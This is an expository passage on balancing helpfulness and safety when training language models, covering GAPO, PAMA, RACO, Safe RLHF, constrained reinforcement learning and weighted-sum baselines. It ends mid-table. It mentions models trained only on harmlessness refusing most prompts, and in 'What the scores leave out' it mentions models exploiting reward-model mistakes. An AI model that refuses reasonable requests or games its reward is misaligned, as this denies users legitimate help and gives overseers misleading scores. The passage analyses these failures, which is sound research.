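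## What happens when helpfulness competes with safety in language models?

Safety losses for language models, unlike robust losses for images, come from people's judgements of answers or from a model trained to imitate those judgements. Studies of the conflict between helpfulness and safety differ both in how they turn judgements into gradients and in how they combine the gradients.

### From judgements to gradients

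With reinforcement learning, a training step has four parts:

1. The language model writes an answer y to a prompt x.
2. A separate reward model for each objective scores the answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the score it expected for that prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage, Aᵢ, on objective i.
4. The algorithm makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

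In its simplest form, the gradient for one answer is

gradient of loss i = −Aᵢ ∇ log πθ(y | x)

The methods below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far one update can change an answer's probability.

For a single answer, the gradients of all the objectives are multiples of the same vector. If a refusal is safer but less helpful than expected, its two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A whole batch can still have a common descent direction because different answers have different gradients.

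DPO instead trains on a fixed set of comparisons for each objective. If the helpfulness raters and the harmlessness raters disagree about which of two answers is better, the two gradients for that pair also point in exactly opposite directions.

The user's weights then determine where training on a weighted sum settles. Suppose the weights are 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, and the model can adjust each pair freely. Let z be the DPO reward of the helpful answer minus that of the refusal. The weighted sum is lowest where σ(z) = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the odds of a refusal against the helpful answer are 16 times those in the reference model, and with β = 0.1 they are about a million times those odds. Depending on β, the same preference weights can produce a mild shift towards refusing or almost certain refusal.

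### GAPO: rescaled gradients with reward models

GAPO, a method by Li and colleagues, rescales gradients before the MGDA step. They tested it on an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two existing reward models, trained on the same dataset, supplied the rewards.

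The baselines include PPO on each reward alone and plain MGDA. They also include Fast RL, which starts with equal reward weights and adjusts them during training, and Safe RLHF, which treats harmlessness as a constraint. The table gives average rewards (higher is better) on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset.

| Method | PKU, helpful | PKU, harmless | HH, helpful | HH, harmless |
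|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Training on helpfulness alone cut the share of harmless answers on PKU-SafeRLHF from 69% to 39%. Training on harmlessness alone raised it to 99%, but the model refused most prompts. GAPO with p = 1 reached 84%, compared with 80% for MGDA, and both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on every score in the table.

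The reward models that produced these scores also supplied the training signal. As a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o rated GAPO with p = 1 well above GAPO with p = 2, although the reward models had scored the two about equally.

The table lacks a baseline that is especially important for GAPO, a fixed, equally weighted sum of the two losses. With p = 1 and two objectives, GAPO's weights are always ½ and ½. The paper's main text applies these weights to the rescaled gradients, but the update formula in its appendix applies them to the original losses. If the training code followed the appendix, GAPO with p = 1 was training on an equally weighted sum, and its good results would be evidence for the weighted sum.

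GAPO also saves memory by using gradients from the model's last layer only, but gradients that agree there may conflict in other layers. For example, a model might have one parameter in its last layer and one in an earlier layer, with full gradients (1, 5) and (2, −4) for the two losses. The last-layer entries, 1 and 2, agree. Dividing each full gradient by its last-layer entry and averaging gives (1, 1.5). A step against this vector raises the second loss at a rate of 4, although a step against (1, 0) would lower both losses.

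### GAPO with user preferences

P-GAPO, the version for user preferences, scales each gradient to length 1 and adds the results using the user's weights, instead of searching for the shortest weighted average of the gradients as MGDA does. The resulting step is not always a common descent direction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it raises the less favoured loss whenever the gradients are more than about 104 degrees apart.

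With exact gradients, training with unequal weights also has no stopping point where the objectives balance. For the one-parameter losses θ² and (θ − 1)², the scaled gradients are +1 and −1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 push θ to 0, just as weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would. Real runs can end between the two extremes because training stops after a set number of steps and noise makes the scaled gradients partly cancel. The front that P-GAPO produces depends on the length of training as well as the weights.

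Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared it with PPO trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. P-GAPO generally did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both beat a method that averages the parameters of two models, each trained on one objective. The scores again came from the reward models used in training.

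### PAMA: weights without gradients

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid comparing gradients altogether. Their method, PAMA, relies on the fact that one answer's gradients are all multiples of the same vector. The length of a weighted average then depends only on the advantages, so the search for the shortest average becomes

choose weights c₁, …, cₘ to minimise (c₁A₁ + … + cₘAₘ)²

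The weighted average can be any number from the smallest advantage to the largest, and the solution is the number in that range closest to zero. For advantages of 2 and 5 it is 2, and for 3 and −1 it is 0. PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero to make training more stable. The combined advantage is therefore the smallest one, or zero if the answer does no better than expected on at least one objective.

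This rule discards useful information when it is applied to each answer separately. Suppose one answer has advantages of 3 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, and another has −1 and 3. PAMA uses neither answer. But if separate parameters control their probabilities, making both answers more likely improves each objective at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. He and Maghsudi omit the average over answers from their derivation and state that this doesn't affect the result, but in this example it does, because the common descent direction appears only when the answers are considered together.

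The same simplification, treating the model's whole output as a single probability, weakens the proof that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. The proof also assumes that each loss has a smoothly changing gradient, but PPO's limit on updates makes the gradient drop abruptly to zero when an answer's probability has risen far enough.

The final step of the proof also has a gap. It works only if the coefficient of the squared gradient is positive, but that coefficient is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage. Requiring slightly smaller step sizes would fix this gap, but not the others.

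### PAMA's results

The largest PAMA experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and its objectives were harmlessness and answer length, not helpfulness. The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, up to a maximum, so the lengths in the last column are approximate.

| Method | Harmlessness reward | Length reward | Approximate characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA variant | −0.28 | 9.08 | 1,270 |
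| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 | 750 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 | 440 |

PAMA gave the shortest answers of the three methods, although He and Maghsudi describe it as optimising both objectives effectively. No method in the table dominates another, because each gain in harmlessness comes with shorter answers. The results are from one random seed, so they can't establish that PAMA found a better trade-off.

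PAMA did score highest on both objectives in a smaller experiment, where GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter model, was trained to write long, positive film reviews. Its sentiment reward was 2.32, compared with 1.62 for the weighted sum and 1.47 for the MGDA variant. Its length reward was 1.42, compared with 1.23 and 1.19. The MGDA variant used ordinary PPO, without PAMA's rule of ignoring negative advantages, so PAMA's lead over it could come from that rule, the choice of weights, or both.

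PAMA's main attraction is that it needs little computation. For 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that MGDA needs about 10¹² operations to choose its weights, while PAMA needs about 10. They call the MGDA calculation infeasible at this scale, but it would add only about 0.1% to the roughly 10¹⁵ operations needed to train such a model on a batch of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Computing and storing a separate gradient for every objective is a more serious burden, which PAMA also avoids.

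### MGDA-Decoupled: a small gain without a harmlessness objective

Vári-Kakas and colleagues used one DPO loss per objective to fine-tune two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2b (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion). Their data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Each answer is scored for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Harmlessness is not one of the objectives, so the results are little evidence about the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

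For each of about 15,000 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer against the highest-scoring answer in the dataset. The table gives the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| One DPO loss from the summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
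| Weighted sum, equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| More weight on the larger losses | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

Vári-Kakas and colleagues report that, on Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled gained 2.3 points over the starting model (2.2 from the rounded figures), the only statistically significant improvement. It also beat the equally weighted sum by about 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen, but they tested significance only against the starting model. The 1.2-point lead would probably not pass a similar test, because the method that puts more weight on larger losses gained 1.5 points on Gemma and that gain was not significant.

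MGDA-Decoupled also beat the equally weighted sum on each of the four objectives with both models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as a sign that it came closer to the Pareto front. The differences are small, from 0.3 to 1.4 points of net win rate. They also tried only equal weights for the sum, so other weights might have done better.

A multi-gradient method has few conflicts to resolve among these objectives, because honesty and truthfulness overlap and all four sets of comparisons use the same prompts and answers. Vári-Kakas and colleagues add that the DPO losses all pull the model towards the same reference copy, especially with a large β, which makes the gradients agree more. They expect a larger benefit with helpfulness and harmlessness but did not test that pair.

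### RACO: helpfulness against harmlessness with DPO

Chen and colleagues trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness with RACO. They used BeaverTails, which has separate comparisons for each objective on prompts that may call for unsafe answers. The safety tests covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, four models with about 4 billion parameters each. They used Llama 3 only in the summarisation tests.

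Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, a method that adjusts its weights during training. They ran each method with five pairs of user weights. Two judge models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then scored the answers. They report that RACO gave the best trade-offs on all four models. They tuned RACO's correction radius c separately for each type of model.

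A second test used GPT-5.1 as the judge, with instructions to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. It covered three pairs of weights, four models and two baselines, for a total of 24 comparisons. RACO's win rate was below 50% in six of them, all on base Qwen or instruction-tuned Gemma at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. The lowest was 43.4%.

Chen and colleagues attribute these losses to RACO's more balanced answers. When the harmlessness weight was high, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, and the judge penalised that. A user who puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness might object to that trade too, so a better-looking Pareto front doesn't show whether the method followed the user's wishes.

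The sample for this test was probably small. The published win rates all match whole or half numbers of wins out of 83, the number of harmful prompts Li and colleagues used. With 83 independent comparisons, a method with no real advantage would often score anywhere from about 39% to 61%, so chance could explain all six of RACO's losses and many of its wins.

In one published example, Chen and colleagues asked three Gemma models with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 for slang terms that describe adult films. The AMoPO and weighted-sum models listed explicit terms, while the RACO model offered genre labels and vocabulary from film studies. The RACO answer is safer but less responsive to the request, even though the user weights strongly favoured helpfulness.

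### Fine-tuning that erodes safety

A developer may also need to protect a model that is already safe. Customers often fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may train it to comply with harmful requests. The task loss then competes with a safety loss that the developer wants to keep low.

SafeGrad (2025) removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. This is PCGrad's projection applied to the task gradient only.

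SafeGrad's experiments track the conflict between the task and safety gradients as the share of harmful data increases. A simple example shows why that share matters. Suppose the safety gradient is (0, 1), and the average task gradient is (2, 0.5) on ordinary examples and (1, −2) on harmful ones. If a fraction q of the data is harmful, the inner product of the task and safety gradients is 0.5 − 2.5q. This is positive until a fifth of the data is harmful, then becomes steadily more negative as the conflict grows.

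In this example, projection would remove the conflicting part of the harmful data's gradient, but the first entry would still contribute to the update. Projection protects only against the kinds of harm that the safety examples cover, because the gradient of the safety loss contains no information about whether a step makes other kinds more likely.

NeuronGuard (2026) projects one of the two conflicting gradients, chosen at random. The choice makes a large difference if the method then adds the two together. The table uses the earlier task gradient of (4, 0) and safety gradient of (−1, 1):

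| Gradient projected | Vector to step against | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Safety | (4, 1) | 16 | −3 |
| Average of the two | (2.5, 2) | 10 | −0.5 |

Projecting the task gradient protects safety, but when the safety gradient is projected instead, the task gradient can still raise the safety loss. If the method chooses which gradient to project at random with equal probability, the safety loss in this example rises on average. This random choice treats the two objectives evenly, so it doesn't suit a developer whose main aim is to preserve safety.

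### How much of the conflict comes from the prompts?

MORA, a proposal from May 2026, attributes much of the conflict between helpfulness and safety to the prompts. If so, changing the training data can move the whole Pareto front, while a better optimiser can only get closer to the existing front or reach a different point on it.

The DPO loss shows how this could work. When the two groups of raters disagree about a pair, one objective's loss is −log σ(z) and the other's is −log σ(−z). Their average can't fall below 0.69, the value at z = 0. If the groups disagree about 60% of the pairs, the equally weighted loss over the whole dataset can't fall below about 0.42, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Halving that share lowers the limit to 0.21.

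RACO's summarisation data has this mixture. Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short, and in 60% of the 92,858 pairs the better summary was the longer one. They measured progress on each objective by averaging σ(log-probability of the preferred summary minus that of the rejected one).

The two scores always add up to 1 on an opposed pair, but can add up to almost 2 on a pair where the objectives agree. If the held-out pairs have the same mixture, the two averages can't add up to more than 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Chen and colleagues report that RACO improved both scores, whereas the other methods usually improved only the more heavily weighted one. Any such joint improvement has to come from the 40% of pairs on which the objectives agree. RACO may learn more effectively from those pairs, but it can't remove the conflict in the other 60%.

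New prompts that add context can sometimes legitimately remove a conflict. The earlier request for help opening a neighbour's lock divided the raters. If the prompt explains that the user is a locksmith hired by the neighbour, both groups of raters may prefer the same answer. The added context lets the model distinguish this case from others that fit the original prompt.

Deleting difficult prompts would also lower both training losses, but users would still ask those questions. Lower losses on an easier dataset therefore aren't evidence that the model handles the conflict between helpfulness and safety better. A fair test of a change to the data would score the old and new models on the same prompts, including ambiguous ones.

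### Where the proofs and the training differ

None of the four methods with reward models or DPO losses has a convergence proof that fully covers its training.

| Method | What the theory covers | What training used |
|---|---|---|
| GAPO | A single exact step, as its length shrinks to zero | PPO with mini-batches and last-layer gradients |
| PAMA | Exact gradients and plain gradient descent | Adam, mini-batches, and updates to a small set of added parameters |
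| MGDA-Decoupled | No convergence proof | AdamW and mini-batches |
| RACO | Exact gradients and plain gradient descent | Mini-batches |

Li and colleagues prove that GAPO's exact direction improves every objective at any point that is not Pareto-stationary. This is weaker than their claim that GAPO converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution. A convergence proof would also need to control step lengths and mini-batch errors.

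Adam and AdamW can turn a common descent direction into one that raises one of the losses, even when the gradients are exact. Suppose the task gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−2, 1). MGDA would step against (4/37, 24/37), which lowers both losses at the same rate. Adam's first step changes both parameters by the same amount, so it effectively steps against (1, 1). The task loss then falls at a rate of 4 and the safety loss rises at a rate of 1. Later steps depend on the recent history of the gradients but can distort the direction in the same way.

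### What the scores leave out

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. When the same reward model is used for both training and testing, a language model can improve its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4o's evaluations of the two versions of GAPO differed from the reward models' scores, which suggests that these scores can be misleading, although GPT-4o is also a proxy.

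One of the sample answers that Li and colleagues published illustrates the problem. The prompt asks for the area of a 20-sided die. The GAPO model correctly treats the die as 20 triangles, while several of the other models use the formula for a flat 20-sided shape. But for edges of 1 inch, it gives an area of 43.3 square inches, when the correct figure is about 8.7. The answer is clear, friendly and detailed, but it doesn't help with homework because it is about five times too large.

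Harmlessness scores can mislead in a different way, because a model can easily earn a high one by refusing requests. The model trained only on harmlessness did this. Adding a helpfulness score exposes extreme cases, but the two averages may still not reveal that a model refuses many reasonable requests and complies with a few very dangerous ones. Detecting this requires reporting results separately for benign and harmful prompts and examining the worst answers as well as the average.

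## Should safety be a loss to trade or a limit to enforce?

A multi-gradient step aims not to worsen safety from its current level. A constraint instead requires the safety loss to end below a level the developer sets, whatever the loss was at the start.

### From a limit to a set of weights

In the earlier example, the task loss is (x − 1)² and the safety loss is (x + 1)². If the developer accepts a safety loss of at most 1, x can be anywhere from −2 to 0. The task loss is lowest in that range at x = 0, where both losses are 1. MGDA cannot use the limit, so a run from x = 3 still stops at x = 1, where the safety loss is 4.

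Optimisation researchers call this the ε-constraint formulation: minimise one objective while the others stay below fixed limits. The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

(x − 1)² + λ[(x + 1)² − 1], with λ ≥ 0

At the solution, the slope with respect to x is zero, so 2(x − 1) + 2λ(x + 1) = 0. At x = 0 this gives λ = 1, so the two losses have equal weight, which the developer set only indirectly by choosing the limit.

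| Limit on safety loss | Best x | Task loss | Multiplier | Equivalent weights on task and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

The multiplier also tells the developer how fast the best task loss falls as the limit is relaxed. At a limit of 1, the multiplier is 1, so relaxing the limit by 0.01 lowers the best task loss by about 0.01. The solution doesn't depend on the units of the safety loss. If the developer multiplies both the safety loss and its limit by ten, the multiplier falls to 0.1 and the best x is still 0.

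A limit can also select a model that does not minimise any weighted sum of the losses. The three earlier models have losses A (0, 1), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (1, 0). A limit of 0.7 on the harmlessness loss rules out A, and B is more helpful than C, so B is the best model within the limit. But a search that uses a multiplier λ would miss B, because at any fixed λ it minimises a weighted sum. It picks A when λ is below 1 and C when λ is above 1. λ rises when the search picks A, which breaks the limit, and falls when it picks C, which is well within the limit, so the search keeps switching between the two.

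### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a language model. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model, whose output is high for harmful answers, on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

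The labels matter because rankings determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged, so a limit on the cost would be meaningless if the model were trained on rankings alone. The cost model's training loss therefore has an extra term for each answer, −log σ(s · cost), where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. This term makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers.

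Dai and colleagues first state the constraint for every possible answer, then relax it to a limit on the average cost, which is easier to enforce with reinforcement learning. Training alternates between two updates. The language model takes a PPO step with weight 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost, and the multiplier then changes by the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit)

where α is a step size. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.08. Once the model meets the limit, λ falls and training shifts back towards helpfulness. This may be why Safe RLHF left harmlessness almost unchanged in the GAPO tests.

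Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, in three rounds, with the limit on average cost set to 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original about 89% and 80% of the time. Each round also added new preference data, and the last two added prompts from researchers who attacked the model, so the gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

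In a closer test of the constraint, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation. A fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same stationary points, so Safe RLHF's advantage may come from the path that training took, or the seven weights may not have included a good one.

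A limit on the average cost permits some very unsafe answers. If 90% of answers have a cost of −6 and the other 10% have a cost of +20, the average is −3.4, which meets the stricter limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

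### Switching between reward and safety

Much of the work on constraints comes from reinforcement learning for robots, where a policy (the rule that chooses actions) earns rewards and incurs costs, and the developer limits the expected total cost. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, 2018) subtracts a penalty for the cost from the reward, much as Safe RLHF does. *CRPO* (2020) takes a step to increase reward when every estimated cost is no more than a small tolerance above its limit, and otherwise takes a step to reduce a cost that is too high, so it needs no multiplier.

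On the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.05 and no tolerance, this rule ends up alternating between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05. The safety loss is 0.90 at one and 1.11 at the other, so the model breaks the limit after every second step. Smaller steps reduce the swing. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) instead sets the threshold for switching back below the limit, and this margin prevents frequent switching.

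### Projecting gradients near the limit

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine switching with gradient projection. Their method, PCRPO, has three zones:

1. If the cost is above the limit by more than a chosen slack, it takes a step on cost alone.
2. If the cost is below the limit by more than a chosen slack, it takes a step on reward alone.
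3. In between, it averages the reward gradient and the gradient that lowers cost. If the two conflict, it first projects each one against the other, as PCGrad does.

Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO on simulated robots. In one task, a walker earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for the effort of its movements, with a cost limit of 40. In another, a humanoid has to stand up with a cost limit of 1,200. PCRPO did better than CRPO on both reward and cost in these two tasks, although safety training began only after 640,000 steps. Gu and colleagues also compared PCRPO with three other constrained methods. On a hopping robot with a cost limit of 25, PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed within the limit, while two of the other methods had difficulty staying within it. On a four-legged robot with a limit of 0.5, PCRPO met the limit and earned a reward comparable to theirs.

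In a further test, PCRPO did better than a version that projects only one gradient, which Gu and colleagues attribute to Yu and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, projects both gradients when there are two objectives, so this test doesn't show that PCRPO improves on PCGrad.

The convergence result is weak. With exact gradients and short steps, each combined step increases reward minus cost. Gu and colleagues conclude that the method converges to optimal performance, but when the gradients conflict at an angle θ, the guaranteed increase is proportional to sin²θ. It falls to zero as the gradients become exactly opposite, which can happen at any Pareto-stationary point in the middle zone. The theorems also do not bound the cost.

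In the one-parameter example, with a limit of 1 and a slack of 0.5 on each side, a run from x = 3 takes safety steps until the safety loss reaches 1.5. The gradients there are exactly opposite, so both projections are zero and the run stops above the limit. Shrinking the slack during training avoids this, and in the walker task it brought the cost to the limit.

### Newer hybrids

Later methods change how the two gradients combine. *KFCPO* (2025) puts more weight on the cost gradient as the policy approaches the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses MGDA to choose actions while the robot collects data, instead of to update the model's parameters.

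In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that moves the cost to the limit from above or below. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, the best permitted policy has a cost equal to the limit. One part of each update increases reward without changing the cost to first order, and the other moves the cost towards the limit in proportion to the remaining gap. With exact gradients, the average squared gap shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, provided the cost gradient never comes close to zero. On one simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than CRPO and another baseline and stayed closer to the limit.

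This table compares the methods on the one-parameter example, with a limit of 1 and small exact steps. Each entry gives the final task loss and safety loss.

| Method | Start at x = 3 | Start at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 0 and 4 | 4 and 0 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Switching (CRPO) | about 1 and 1 | about 1 and 1 |
| PCRPO, fixed slack of 0.5 | 0.60 and 1.50 | 1.67 and 0.50 |
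| Boundary-seeking | 1 and 1 | 9 and 1 |

Starting from x = −3, the boundary-seeking method stops at x = −2, where the safety loss is exactly at the limit, although moving right would lower both losses. This is consistent with the theorem of Fan and colleagues, under which a run that converges reaches a stationary point on the boundary, but not necessarily the best one. Treating a limit as a target is also questionable for safety, because the method can raise the safety loss even when this does not improve task performance.

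*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces the budget on average cost with a risk between 0 and 1, estimated by a network. The exact risk is zero only if the policy will never enter an unsafe state. When the task and risk gradients conflict, the method projects both and scales the results to equal length. The paper proves that every such step improves both objectives if the gradients are exact and the step is short enough, whereas PCRPO's theorems cover only their sum. When the gradients are almost exactly opposite, the method reduces risk alone. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the trained policy stayed safe from every state tested, and its average result was 1.05% short of the optimum.

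### What a limit needs

A limit is useful only if its number has a clear meaning, as a robot's maximum speed does. An average cost of −3 on a learned scale is hard to interpret, and Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, so the meaning of −3 may have changed between rounds.

The measurement also has to be accurate in absolute terms. If the measured safety loss in the example is always 0.5 too low, a limit of 1 gives x = 0.22, where the true loss is 1.5. A constant error like this doesn't affect MGDA or a weighted sum, because it doesn't change the gradients. Learned costs have less regular errors, which can mislead every method. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

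A limit may be impossible to meet. Suppose the lowest average cost the model can reach is 1 above the limit. Under Safe RLHF's update rule with its third-round settings, λ rises from 1 to 4.4 after 20 updates and to 18 after 25, so the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. Unless the developer notices or caps λ, helpfulness soon has almost no effect on training.

Even a feasible limit can cause oscillation, because the multiplier reacts to violations only after they occur. In the example, if steps are small but the multiplier's step size is larger than the model's, the run repeatedly overshoots the limit near x = 0 before settling. Fan and colleagues note that multiplier methods can be sensitive and oscillate in practice too.

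Trading safety against the other losses avoids these problems because it needs no threshold, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. With exact gradients and small enough steps, MGDA guarantees only that the safety loss won't end above its starting value, so a dangerous starting model may remain dangerous.

For a model that is already safe, a loose limit can be worse than trading. At x = −0.5 the safety loss is 0.25. MGDA leaves it there, but a limit of 1 lets training raise it to 1. The developer can prevent this by setting the limit at the starting loss, but even then the two approaches divide the gains differently. In the two-parameter version, where both losses also include y², a model at x = 0 and y = 1 has losses of 2 and 2. MGDA lowers both to 1. A limit of 2 on the safety loss lets training lower the task loss to 0.34, but the safety loss stays at 2.

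## Do multi-gradient methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

Two independent studies from 2022 found that multi-gradient methods did no better than a carefully tuned weighted sum. Both studies predate MoDo and MoRe, and neither included training on safety losses. Later theory showed that a weighted sum can miss some trade-offs, whatever weights the developer tries.

### The plain sum

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the simplest baseline, an unweighted sum of the losses, with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods, including one that draws its weights at random. They tuned regularization for every method, chose models on validation data and reported scores on separate test data.

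No method consistently beat the plain sum on images of two digits, CelebA's 40 facial attributes, Cityscapes street scenes or simulated robot-arm tasks. The robot-arm result weakens the earlier evidence for PCGrad. Yu and colleagues had found that a model trained the ordinary way learned fewer than half of those tasks. Kurin and colleagues think this baseline did badly because the tasks' rewards weren't on a common scale. When they rescaled the rewards and added other standard stabilisers, the plain sum performed about as well as PCGrad.

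The study's CelebA comparison used three runs per method, so it can't rule out small differences between methods. In the image tests, MGDA used gradients with respect to the shared network's output instead of its parameters, a common approximation that takes less compute than exact MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting. MGDA can stop at a point where the sum of the losses could still fall, so it tends to leave the training losses higher. When Kurin and colleagues removed other regularisation on CelebA, the specialised methods overfitted later than training on the plain sum did, but training on the plain sum and stopping early gave comparable accuracy. If this explanation is right, better test accuracy isn't evidence that a method has resolved a conflict between objectives.

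### Tuned weights

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. They limited the models to 120 million parameters so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each pair of languages, they tried nine weightings at six learning rates and traced the front from these 54 runs. They then trained models with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, using the same batch size and number of steps.

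On the training data, every method ended on the front that the weighted sums had traced. In most runs the methods' weights barely changed, so they behaved much like fixed weights. On French and Romanian test data, one weighted sum did better on both languages than any of the other methods. Its weights were about 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the other methods settled on nearly equal weights. Xin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on Romanian, which has 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French.

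Tuned weighted sums also clearly beat the other methods on Cityscapes. One of its losses is about ten times as large as the other, and most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues had seen no clear differences on this dataset with equal weights, but they could pick a different model for each performance measure, which hides the trade-off between tasks.

Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in so many earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. Researchers commonly try three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues found that the best score then depended heavily on where the grid started. Changing the starting point caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so error bars from repeated runs at one learning rate can miss the main source of uncertainty.

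Comparisons between multi-gradient methods and the weighted sum can be unreliable. On CelebA, published error rates range from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA and from 8.71% to 9.99% for the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues measured test errors of 9.53% for MGDA and 9.23% for the weighted sum, a gap of 0.30 points. The weighted sum's error was 8.73% on validation data, so switching from test to validation data lowered it by 0.50 points, more than the gap between the methods. They suspect that many of the published figures are validation scores.

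### Where no weights will do

For convex losses, no algorithm can beat a weighted sum with the right weights, provided that training converges, because every point on the Pareto front minimises some weighted sum. Neural network losses aren't convex, so this result doesn't settle whether multi-gradient methods can do better on neural networks.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) responds to critics of multi-gradient methods by analyzing linear networks. It argues that when tasks share too few features, weighted sums generally can't reach the whole Pareto front and are especially likely to miss balanced trade-offs.

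For example, suppose three tasks each predict a target with variance 1, and any two targets have a correlation of −0.3. The tasks share one learned feature, which each task multiplies by its own coefficient. For a given feature, a task's lowest loss is then 1 minus the squared correlation between the feature and the task's target.

| Shared feature | Task 1 loss | Task 2 loss | Task 3 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
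| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Serves tasks 1 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Serves tasks 1 and 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Serves tasks 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

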